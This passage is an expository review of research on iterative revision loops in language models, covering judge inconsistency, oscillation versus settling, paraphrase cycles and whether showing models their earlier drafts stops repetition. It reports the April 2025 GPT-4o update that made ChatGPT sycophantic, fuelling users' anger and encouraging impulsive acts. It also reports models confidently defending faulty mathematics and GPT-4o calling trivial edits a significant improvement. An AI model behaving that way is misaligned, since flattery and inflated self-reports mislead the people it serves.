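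Newer judges also vary in how consistent they are. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of its judgments, compared with 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer violations with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. But greater capability doesn't always help, according to earlier work cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026).

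Many of the apparent cycles come from unstable verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) excluded verdicts that changed when the summaries swapped places. At most 1.7 per cent of the remaining triples were cycles, although some of these rates are based on few triples. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared every pair among 80 responses and found 639 cycles in 82,160 triples, or 0.8 per cent. JEV, the model under test, also gave a probability for each choice. When that probability was below 50 per cent, swapping the order changed the winner in 37 per cent of pairs. When it was above 95 per cent, swapping the order changed the winner in none of the 12,103 pairs. If cycles disappear once order-dependent verdicts are removed, they are more likely to reflect an unreliable critic than the lack of a best output.

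Even so, not all of the inconsistency is noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compared models' choices with those expected from one underlying ranking plus random variation. The choices departed significantly from this pattern in every combination of model and dataset, and several hidden rankings predicted them better than one. Such a judge is a little like a committee whose members disagree. But the paper tested for a subtler kind of inconsistency than cycles. If a judge usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. A judge can fail this test and still rank the three drafts in the same order every time.

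Ties also complicate the measurements. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts two kinds of inconsistency: cycles, and cases in which a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. The condolence letters are a case of the second kind, because the sender has no preference between A and B or between B and $A^+$, but prefers $A^+$ to A. *TrustJudge* would count a judge that reported these preferences accurately as inconsistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites a finding that ties drive 85 to 90 per cent of transitivity violations, so many recorded violations may come from gaps in preference, or from differences too small for the judge to detect, rather than from circular preferences.

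The drafts in a correction loop are often close in quality, so these problems probably matter more there than in comparisons of unrelated answers. Ten drafts contain 120 triples. If 0.8 per cent of triples form cycles, ten drafts will contain about one cycle on average, and at 4 per cent about five. A cycle does harm only if the loop compares those drafts in an order that follows the cycle.

### Wishes that form during the exchange

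The people in the examples so far knew what they wanted from the start. Psychologists who study constructed preferences have found that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, and that how the question is asked affects which preference they form.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a classic example in 1971. Many people who chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one still put a higher price on the chance of the large prize. They ranked the same two bets one way when choosing and the opposite way when naming a price.

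In an experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, students considered whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits would pay about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest about $16. The amounts depended on an arbitrary number, but the ranking of the products was stable, with nearly all the students valuing the keyboard above a trackball. Later attempts to reproduce the experiment found that the digits had a much weaker effect.

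These experiments didn't involve successive drafts, so they show only that a loop's target could move, not how often it does. They suggest that someone may know they want a warmer letter without having a specific amount of warmth in mind. The first draft might then influence how much they ask for.

A moving target can produce the same swings as over-correction. Suppose that a person would normally want a letter of 200 words, but that reading one that is too long makes them want something shorter than usual, and the reverse. If a draft is $e_t$ words too long, they ask for a letter $m e_t$ words shorter than 200. A reviser that does exactly as asked then produces

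$$e_{t+1} = -m\,e_t$$

With $m = 0.5$, a draft that starts 40 words too long becomes 20 too short, then 10 too long, then 5 too short. With $m = 1$, it alternates between 240 and 160 words forever. A reviser with a gain of $1 + m$, working for a person with a fixed target of 200 words, would produce drafts of the same lengths, so we can't tell from the lengths alone whether the reviser overreacts or the person's wishes shift.

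People can instead get used to whatever they read, so that their wishes move towards the draft. The loop then settles sooner, but on something closer to the first draft than to what they would have chosen without seeing it.

### ChatGPT's changes of personality

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT in 2025 resemble a correction loop at the scale of training. The company released a model, received complaints about its personality and revised the model.

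In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT much more flattering, a kind of excessive agreement usually called sycophancy. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed to the model's sycophancy when combined. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but most automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like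 it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

GPT-5 followed on 7 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. In tests designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent. OpenAI also warned that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

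Eight days later, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, users had found the first version "too reserved and professional". The new version would include brief acknowledgements such as "Good question". OpenAI reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests, but called warmth without sycophancy an ongoing research challenge.

In November, GPT-5.1 became warmer still. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) illustrated the change with the model answering a stressed user with "I've got you". A technology blogger singled out that phrase in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) and called the new default "a glaring regression".

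The adjustments continued in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational on 22 January and "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. Later updates reduced overly declarative phrasing, teasers at the end of answers and excessive bullet points.

This sequence is consistent with there being no single best personality. In April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI wrote similarly that "a single default can't capture every preference". In November it added that style preferences vary between conversations. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities, and GPT-5.1 expanded the menu to eight styles, including the default. Offering several styles replaces one correction loop, whose users want conflicting things, with several loops that each have a better chance of satisfying their users.

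The case doesn't show that conflicting wishes caused the changes, though. OpenAI didn't say that its work on flattery made GPT-5 seem reserved, and we can't tell from users' complaints whether the same people objected each time. ChatGPT also didn't clearly return to an earlier state, since the warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than the original on OpenAI's tests. Forgetting doesn't explain the sequence well either, because OpenAI had published two accounts of the April failure and built new tests for sycophancy before it released GPT-5.

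### Where the answer can be checked

This view can't explain why loops fail on questions with one right answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answers to yes-or-no questions more than six times in ten rounds, even though each question had only one right answer. The loop in the earlier email example also cycled, although the critic accepted only one of the four possible emails.

Having several acceptable outputs should make it easier for a loop to finish. A loop that stops at the first acceptable output can't swing between two of them. If the critic in that example had also accepted an email that was warm but not formal, the loop would have ended after its first edit.

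For one person with settled wishes, this explanation works only if something keeps the loop running after it has produced a draft they would accept. The procedure may require a fixed number of rounds, an assistant may keep offering alternatives, or a model may criticise its own draft although the person would have accepted it. In the last case, the critic is also at fault, so both explanations apply. The argument is stronger for groups, because a majority may have a genuine objection to every possible draft.

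One way to test the explanation is to show the person each draft the loop alternated between, separately, and ask whether they would use it. If they accept every one, the loop could have stopped at any of them. If they reject some, the loop was moving between good and bad drafts, and a faulty critic or reviser is a more likely cause. But people whose wishes form as they read may answer differently depending on which draft they see first, so the test should vary the order.

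## Do loops cycle or settle? What the measurements show

Some loops clearly swing between versions, but we can't tell from the four explanations how many do. Wu and colleagues saw no evidence of lasting oscillation, and their polished abstracts mostly stopped changing. They argue that repeated revision moves a text towards wording the model tends to produce, where it stays. If most loops behave like this, oscillation is the exception, and the usual danger is that a loop settles on the model's usual wording instead of what the person wants.

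### Textual relaxation

Wu and colleagues call this process textual relaxation, by analogy with a physical system that returns to rest after a disturbance. They ran the loop at two values of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable word. They also tested a smaller set of older abstracts.

| Abstracts and temperature | Had a round with no change | Reached an approximate fixed point | Average rounds to an exact fixed point | Unchanged in the tenth round |
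|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from 2025, default | 94% | 100% | 4.7 | 56% |
| 50 from 2025, temperature 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 92% |
| 15 from 2020, temperature 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 | 80% |

At temperature 0, the first revision changed 5.9 per cent of the text on average, and the tenth changed 0.03 per cent. At the default temperature, the average size of the edit, as a share of the text, closely followed this curve:

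$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007$$

The first term shrinks by about 60 per cent every round, but the second does not shrink, so the edits level off at about 0.7 per cent of the text, or roughly eight characters in a 1,200-character abstract.

The table also shows that an exact fixed point isn't always permanent. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts went through a round without any change, but only 28 were unchanged in the last round. The other 19 had stopped changing and then started again. Even at temperature 0, four abstracts did this. Wu and colleagues compare each version with the next one and with the last, but they don't count returns to earlier wordings, so a hyphen that was repeatedly added and removed would look much like a series of new small edits.

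The instructions favoured settling. They told the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing.

To check whether the settled texts were good, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions of ten abstracts: the original, the first revision and the tenth. It chose the tenth every time and gave it perfect scores for clarity, conciseness and scientific style. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that preferred the last version only 75 per cent of the time would still choose it in all ten cases about one time in 18. The scores are also oddly generous, since the average for style rose from 4.1 out of 5 after one revision to 5.0 after ten, although the texts had almost stopped changing after one or two rounds. The paper doesn't mention hiding the order of the versions from Gemini, and a visible order may have favoured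 the latest one. Gemini's approval also doesn't show whether the people who wrote the abstracts would have accepted the new wording.

### Two-step cycles in paraphrasing

An instruction to paraphrase doesn't let the model leave a good sentence alone, because an unchanged text isn't a paraphrase. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, eight models paraphrased English sentences for 15 rounds, working only from the latest version each time. Write $d$ for the edit distance between two versions as a share of their length. The paper scores a run of $M$ versions by comparing each one with the version two rounds earlier:

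$$\tau = 1 - \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i=3}^{M} d(y_i,\, y_{i-2})$$

A score of 1 means every version is identical to the one from two rounds earlier. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, Mistral 7B 0.71, Llama 3 8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

But a text that has stopped changing also scores 1, since each version then matches all the recent ones. To detect alternation, we also need the distance between neighbouring versions, which is close to zero at a fixed point but larger in a two-step cycle, even though versions two rounds apart match.

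One of the paper's examples passes this test. GPT-4o mini repeatedly paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. The ninth paraphrase differs from the eighth in five words (one has "protection" where the other has "safeguard", for example) but from the seventh in only one. The paper's maps of the distances between all pairs of versions also alternate between light and dark from round to round. So the high scores don't come only from texts that had stopped changing.

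The alternation was hard to break. It persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, when they switched among four models, and when they raised the temperature to 1.5, above which the output turned to nonsense. A prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5 per cent of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62 when the edits moved words around, but only to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms.

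The temperature test may understate the effect of randomness. In each round the model generated ten paraphrases, and the researchers normally kept the most probable one, which removes much of the variation that a higher temperature adds. When they picked one at random instead, the cycle weakened.

The paper attributes the cycles to reversibility. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that has to change B can easily go back to A. When the model also saw the previous version and had to avoid both, it cycled through three versions.

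Other reversible tasks gave similar scores, including 0.86 for polishing and 0.87 for translation between English and Chinese, but these scores are harder to interpret. The translation loop alternates because its instructions switch between the two languages. The polishing score could come partly from texts that had nearly stopped changing, like the abstracts of Wu and colleagues.

### Three hundred rounds of small changes

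Ten or fifteen rounds may be too few to show what a loop does in the long run. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran loops for 300 rounds in *Mutation Without Variation*. They asked models to mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid, and accepted every valid result, whether or not it was an improvement. In one run, the model alternated between two programs for most of the 300 rounds.

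The main experiment ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 150 times, once for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. In 71 per cent of runs, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 270 different programs from the same starting points, so the model had plenty of unused options.

The researchers also reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps its structure but omits details such as whether the agent turns left or right. With the instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", runs averaged 52 different programs but only 1.7 different skeletons. The structure had almost reached a fixed point while the details kept changing.

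A different instruction could prevent this. When the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", runs averaged 269 programs and 140 skeletons. The model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs in a run, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301. The comparison of models is less certain because each combination of model and prompt had only one run.

Short cycles were common in these runs, so models often returned to old programs, but this does not show that most runs became stuck between two of them. Gurkan and colleagues map every move between programs and look for closed paths. A run that goes from program A to program B and back just once therefore adds a two-step cycle to the map, even if it never visits either program again.

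### What counts as the same output

The paraphrases in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* settled without oscillating. This result and the finding of two-step cycles can both be true, because the experiment compared meaning instead of wording. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Two wordings of one sentence have nearly the same embedding, so a loop could alternate between them forever and still count as settled.

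The answer also depends on how close two versions must be to count as the same. Fifty rewrites of one sentence formed five successive clusters under the strictest of three thresholds, two under the middle one, and one under the loosest.

The paper's negation loop did not produce a two-step cycle, even though two negations should restore the original sentence. This is probably because the model summarised each sentence before negating it "in an abstract way", which lost too much information for the next negation to recover.

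An answer can also get much longer while its meaning barely changes. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) had one copy of a model write answers to factual questions while another criticised them. When the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the answer grew from 110 words to 162 between the third and fourth drafts, but its meaning moved by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 2. Across 60 questions, the changes in meaning tended to shrink, though they shrank in every round in only about 5 per cent of runs.

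Some properties of a text settle more firmly than others. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that toxicity was pulled more strongly towards a typical level than length was.

Convergence can also mean that different starting points lead to the same result. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a study of loops that make code more readable, tests this by starting from several variants of the same code. Every run could stop changing and still fail this test, because each variant could settle on a different version. Gurkan and colleagues note that these loops restructured the code heavily at first and then stabilised, but that some prompts made them alternate between a few versions.

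### Loops that can declare themselves finished

Most of these experiments ran for a fixed number of rounds, but Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let the models decide when to stop. Each model rewrote its own system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behavior, starting from an empty one. In each round, it could draft a new version, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and adopt the draft or declare the process finished. It also left a note explaining each change, so the loop had some memory.

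Six models did nine runs each, usually with a limit of 20 versions. A third of the runs had no set goal, a third aimed at the model's own happiness and a third aimed at making the model better. For some runs in the last group, Stroganov later compared old and new versions. The model answered one of its own test questions under each version, then chose the better answer without being told which version had produced which answer. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

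| Model | Runs declared finished, out of 9 | Drafts rejected | New version better | Old version better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

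GPT-4o adopted nearly every draft it wrote. Stroganov let one run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't finished. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of that run, but about 30 per cent of its distinct words were new in each version. In one revision, GPT-4o changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and called the result a significant improvement. The prompt's wording never settled, but GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell apart the answers that the different versions produced.

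The Claude models probably lost little by stopping early. Most of their gains came from the first version. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two were no different.

Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a true cycle. In one of its happiness runs, it adopted a persona called the Weaver, replaced it with the Gardener because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and later dropped the Gardener because tending a garden felt like a responsibility. Both personas came back several times, usually after four or five rounds. Each replacement had a reason, but together the reasons formed a cycle, like the majority's preferences among three drafts of a press release. The notes between rounds didn't prevent this, but they mainly explained the latest change. A longer record might have exposed the cycle.

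Models also declared themselves finished more often with no set goal (15 of 18 runs) than when the goal was to become better (7 of 18). With three runs for each combination of model and goal, the exact rates are uncertain. Declaring a loop finished also doesn't show that it reached a fixed point, because a model that stops after one version might have changed it if asked to continue.

A stopping rule does not guarantee that a loop will stop early. Shrivastava tested a rule that ended the loop as soon as the critic approved a draft, but the loop still ran to its limit of six rounds.

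### Settling without getting better

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) found that a loop can settle without becoming more accurate. The "non-convergence" in its subtitle means that the answers don't approach the truth, although the text itself tends to settle. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly reviewed their own work on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions. The average edit fell from 19.3 per cent of the text in the first two rounds to 8.7 per cent in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly.

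These texts settled much less completely than the polished abstracts. Only 4 of 24 GPT-4o mini runs levelled off at edits below 2 per cent, and only 9 levelled off below 5 per cent.

In half of the runs, DeVilling added one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or the verification of a fact. The next edit was 28 per cent larger than the second-round edit, and later edits didn't dwindle. DeVilling concludes that contact with something outside the text restores progress. But a larger edit isn't necessarily better, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the runs with a check. In the other rounds, DeVilling instructed the models not to add new information, which may explain some of the stalling.

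In *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, a summary of the experiment, DeVilling considers the objection that the models were only approaching a standard phrasing, and replies that accuracy would then have risen. This doesn't follow, since a model can have a standard phrasing for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

Later rounds added little in other experiments too. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised answers to a set of questions up to five times, and the gain in correct information levelled off immediately. Answers from a second model sometimes produced a larger initial gain, but it didn't last, even though the two models made different mistakes on about 30 per cent of the questions.

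Shrivastava found no reliable difference in quality between the first draft and the sixth. Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785. Some of that gain probably isn't real, because the scores came from a small model and the highest of six noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, the best draft came between the second and third rounds on average, so a loop that runs until the text settles may end with a worse draft than one it produced earlier.

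A loop can also make the output worse. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) tested vague requests for improvement and found that the outcome depended on the task. When asked for ideas, the models began to repeat themselves. Their code grew more and more complex, so it neither settled nor cycled, and in mathematics they confidently defended faulty work.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

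The instruction is the best-supported explanation for these different results, because several researchers changed it while keeping the model the same, and the behaviour changed too. Randomness seems to affect mainly how much a text jitters. Nobody has properly isolated the effect of letting a model leave the text unchanged. The abstracts settled when the model was allowed to do this and the paraphrases alternated when it wasn't, but those experiments also used different models, texts and measures.

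For now, loops seem mostly to settle when the task is polishing, apart from small edits that continue, but not when the task demands a new version every time. These results reveal little about loops with a critic, because most of the experiments repeated one fixed instruction. When loops do include critiques, it isn't rare for them to return to an earlier answer. This happened on between 4 and 15 per cent of the problems in the CyberCorrect tests, and many failed runs with exact feedback ended by repeating a draft.

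A better experiment would start with people who need a real piece of writing, such as a letter. A model would revise each letter for 50 rounds under three instructions: rewrite it, improve it only where necessary, or improve it until no further change is needed. Some runs would repeat a fixed instruction, and others would use a new critique each round. The researchers would save every version and measure how much versions one to ten rounds apart differ in wording and meaning. They would also have the model revise the same draft several times independently, to find out how much two versions differ by chance.

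The people who needed the letters would then read the versions in random order and mark the ones they would send. If the versions alternated only when the model had to rewrite, the instruction to rewrite would be the main cause. If they also alternated when the model could leave the text alone, and people would send some versions but not others, the loop would be repeatedly losing and recovering something people wanted. If the letters settled on versions that nobody would send, Wu and colleagues would be right about how loops behave, but people would still need different letters.

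## Does showing a model its earlier attempts stop the repetition?

Tests have mostly contradicted the view that loops repeat themselves because they lack memory. That view predicts that a model that can read its earlier attempts will repeat them less often and succeed more often. But models often return to a rejected draft while the draft and the objection to it are still in the prompt, and deleting the record can help them stop doing this.

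In the largest test, by Jiang and colleagues, a program reports every remaining fault in each draft, and the model sees all its earlier drafts and the reports on them. When a loop fails in this test, the reason can't be a missing record or an unreliable critic.

### Nineteen models with an exact critic

The researchers set 480 tasks of each of three kinds. Length tasks ask for a text with an exact number of words that also keeps certain words or phrases. Lexical tasks require particular words, sometimes in a given position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid some words or limit the length of each sentence. A run succeeds if a single draft meets every demand within eight revisions. These are the success rates, in per cent, for eight of the 19 models:

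| Model | Length, first draft | Length, after eight revisions | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
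| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

The average success rate across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed about three of its 1,440 tasks. So a loop that keeps its history can be almost perfectly reliable with a strong model and an exact checker. But larger models didn't always revise better. On length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large.

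Better first drafts don't explain these gaps. Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models the same first drafts for 240 length tasks. When both models started from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4 per cent of the time and GLM-4 9B succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time.

### What models do when asked for 20 more words

The researchers also used the length tasks to measure gain directly. They asked ten models to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words, using the same texts for every model, and compared each requested change with the change the model made.

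Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction in 90 per cent of cases. It left the word count unchanged in 6 per cent and made the error larger in 21 per cent, sometimes by going too far in the right direction. Qwen3 8B made the error larger in only 14 per cent of cases but left the word count unchanged in half. With eight chances at each task, Llama still succeeded on 79.4 per cent of the length tasks and Qwen3 8B on only 9.6 per cent, which suggests that a model that sometimes increases the error can do better in a loop than one that often leaves the length unchanged.

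Training models to follow instructions reduced some of these faults and increased others. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B moved in the right direction only 31 per cent of the time. For Qwen3 8B, training cut the share of edits that enlarged the error from 47 to 14 per cent, but raised the share that left the length unchanged from 36 to 50 per cent.

The gain can also depend on the direction of the request. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it. That alone wouldn't keep the length oscillating, because the model would make a long text too short once and then approach the target from below.

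These measurements only roughly predict what happens in a full loop. A separate response curve fitted to each model predicted its later edits 11 per cent more accurately than one curve shared by all of them. But for six of the nine models compared, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve. A model that responds to a request when it first sees a text may stop responding several rounds later.

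### Stuck more often than swinging

Across all the models, 12,170 runs failed. Most contained at least one recurrence, with the old and new drafts matching exactly. The percentages below show how the failed runs divide:

| Task | Failed runs | Ended at a fixed point | Ended in a cycle | Other recurrence | No recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,272 | 55.4 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Lexical | 4,805 | 48.9 | 8.7 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
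| Compositional | 2,093 | 71.2 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

With exact feedback and a full history, failing loops got stuck on one bad draft (a fixed point) about five times as often as they swung between several (a cycle). Cycles still occurred in roughly a tenth of the failures, even though the prompt contained both the old drafts and the reasons for rejecting them.

Runs that repeat earlier drafts are also less likely to succeed later. Jiang and colleagues looked at length tasks that were still unfinished after four revisions and compared runs in which every revision had repeated an earlier draft with runs that had no repeats. After adjusting for differences such as the size of the remaining error, they estimated that the odds of later success were only 4.7 per cent as high in the runs with only repeats. If a run without repeats had a 50 per cent chance of finishing, a comparable run with only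 repeats would have a chance of about 4.5 per cent.

This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since a model may repeat itself because it can't do the task. Allowing more revisions rarely helped either. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 stopped because the full transcript no longer fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

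### Deleting the transcript

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the history contributes to the repetition. They took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one in two ways, once with the whole conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the current list of faults. Everything else was the same, including the number of revisions left.

The main comparison used length tasks, with 83 repeated drafts by Llama 3.1 8B that were too long and 120 by GLM-4 9B that were too short. Deleting the history raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Edits in the right direction also became more common, by 33 and 25 points, so the new drafts weren't just trivial variations on the old ones. Later repetition fell by 34 and 28 points.

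Success rose much less. Llama finished 18 of the 83 tasks without the history and 9 with it, and GLM finished 10 of 120 instead of 4. One of the researchers' two statistical methods couldn't rule out chance as the explanation for Llama's gain. Most of the loops stopped returning to their old drafts but failed in some other way.

A smaller test with GLM used 60 repeated drafts from lexical and compositional tasks and varied how much of the conversation was kept. With the full history, 10 per cent of the next drafts were new. The share rose to 25 per cent with only the last two exchanges, 52 per cent with only the last one and 67 per cent with none. Final success stayed at or below 5 per cent in every condition.

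One plausible reason is that language models learn to continue patterns, so when the same draft appears three times in a conversation, the model may write it a fourth time. The experiment can't confirm this, because deleting the history also shortens the prompt and changes where the current draft appears in it.

The researchers ran the same comparison on 868 repeated drafts by three other models, covering three types of lexical and compositional task. Depending on the model and task, the effect of deleting the history ranged from lowering the share of new drafts by 61 percentage points to raising it by 36. Success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the ninth had only 11 drafts, too few to say much about.

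Much of the reversal comes from 209 of the 868 cases, in which the model had returned its first draft unchanged at the first revision. Deleting the history in these cases recreates the exact prompt that produced the repeat. Because the models always picked the most probable next word, they wrote the same text again in 199 of the 209 cases. As the earlier proof showed, a deterministic loop without memory that returns its draft unchanged once will do so forever. When the researchers left out the 209 cases, deleting the history increased the share of new drafts in seven of the nine combinations.

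This is the experiment's clearest support for the forgetting view, but it is narrow. The history helped here by making the prompt different from the previous one, and irrelevant text might have done the same. The matched comparisons also used only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The strongest models rarely failed these tasks, so they produced few repeated drafts to study.

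### The same wrong program, ten times

Programming allows a similar test, because running a program shows whether it works. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs over ten attempts. The model saw only the critique in one condition and the full history of revisions in the other.

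Showing the models their earlier attempts didn't raise the share of programs they repaired, and it lowered that share by 7.5 percentage points on the competition-level APPS programming problems. Among the failed runs, about 38 per cent produced the same wrong program for all ten attempts when the model saw only the critique, compared with about 49 per cent when it had the full history.

The study also found that the model was 36 times as likely to repair a failing program if another of its first attempts at the same task had passed. Repair therefore depended mostly on whether the model could already solve the problem. If it can't, seeing its earlier failures won't give it the idea it needs.

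Newer coding models stall in a similar way. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models including GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.5 made most of their successful repairs in the first two passes, then kept making similar changes in the same parts of the code. Giving them more room to reason generally didn't help. The problem therefore isn't confined to small or old models, though this result doesn't isolate the effect of history.

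Starting over can work better than repairing a failed attempt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied agents that write programs to do tasks such as lifting and stacking. When agents reflected in writing on their failures, they succeeded on 56.0 per cent of the tasks they had failed. Generating a new program instead succeeded more often and took less text and time.

The strongest evidence that keeping the history reduces repetition comes from *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 and GPT-4 wrote programs to solve programming-contest problems, DeepSeek R1 acted as the critic, and an online judge tested each program. On 47 problems, the study compared a loop that kept the whole conversation with one that cleared it before every revision. With GPT-5, 12 per cent of revisions had the same kind of failure as the previous attempt when the history was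 kept, compared with 42 per cent when it was cleared. With GPT-4, the figures were 14 and 41 per cent.

The loop with a history also solved more problems, 19 instead of 14 with GPT-5 and 12 instead of 8 with GPT-4. With so few problems, neither difference is statistically significant.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the findings on repeated programs, because the measures differ. The judge reports only a few kinds of failure, such as a wrong answer, a crash or a program that runs too slowly. Two completely different programs can both give wrong answers, and a program that goes from giving wrong answers to running too slowly may be no closer to a solution.

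Clearing the conversation erased the critic's memory as well as the reviser's, so part of the benefit of keeping the history may come from a critic that can see which of its hints have already failed. As Tabassum and colleagues describe it, the prompt after clearing kept the latest verdict and hint but not the latest program. A memoryless loop usually still has its current draft, whereas the model here may have had to start again from a hint about code it could no longer see.

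### Ruling out answers that have already failed

In multiple-choice questions, a model could use its history to eliminate options. If a question has four options and the model is told each time it chooses wrongly, it will be right by the fourth attempt as long as it never repeats a choice.

Showing a model its earlier attempts often doesn't stop the repetition. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with every earlier answer and all the feedback in the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even after being told that these were wrong.

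More detailed feedback helped but didn't solve the problem. The best feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini when it saw the correct answer, plus the full solution when available, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 per cent below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback.

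Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 96 per cent of the time. It attributed between 0 and 31 per cent of the errors to poor feedback, depending on the task and the version of Claude, and most of the rest to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. The researchers tested whether overconfidence, familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps explained this failure to use feedback, and found no consistent link with any of them.

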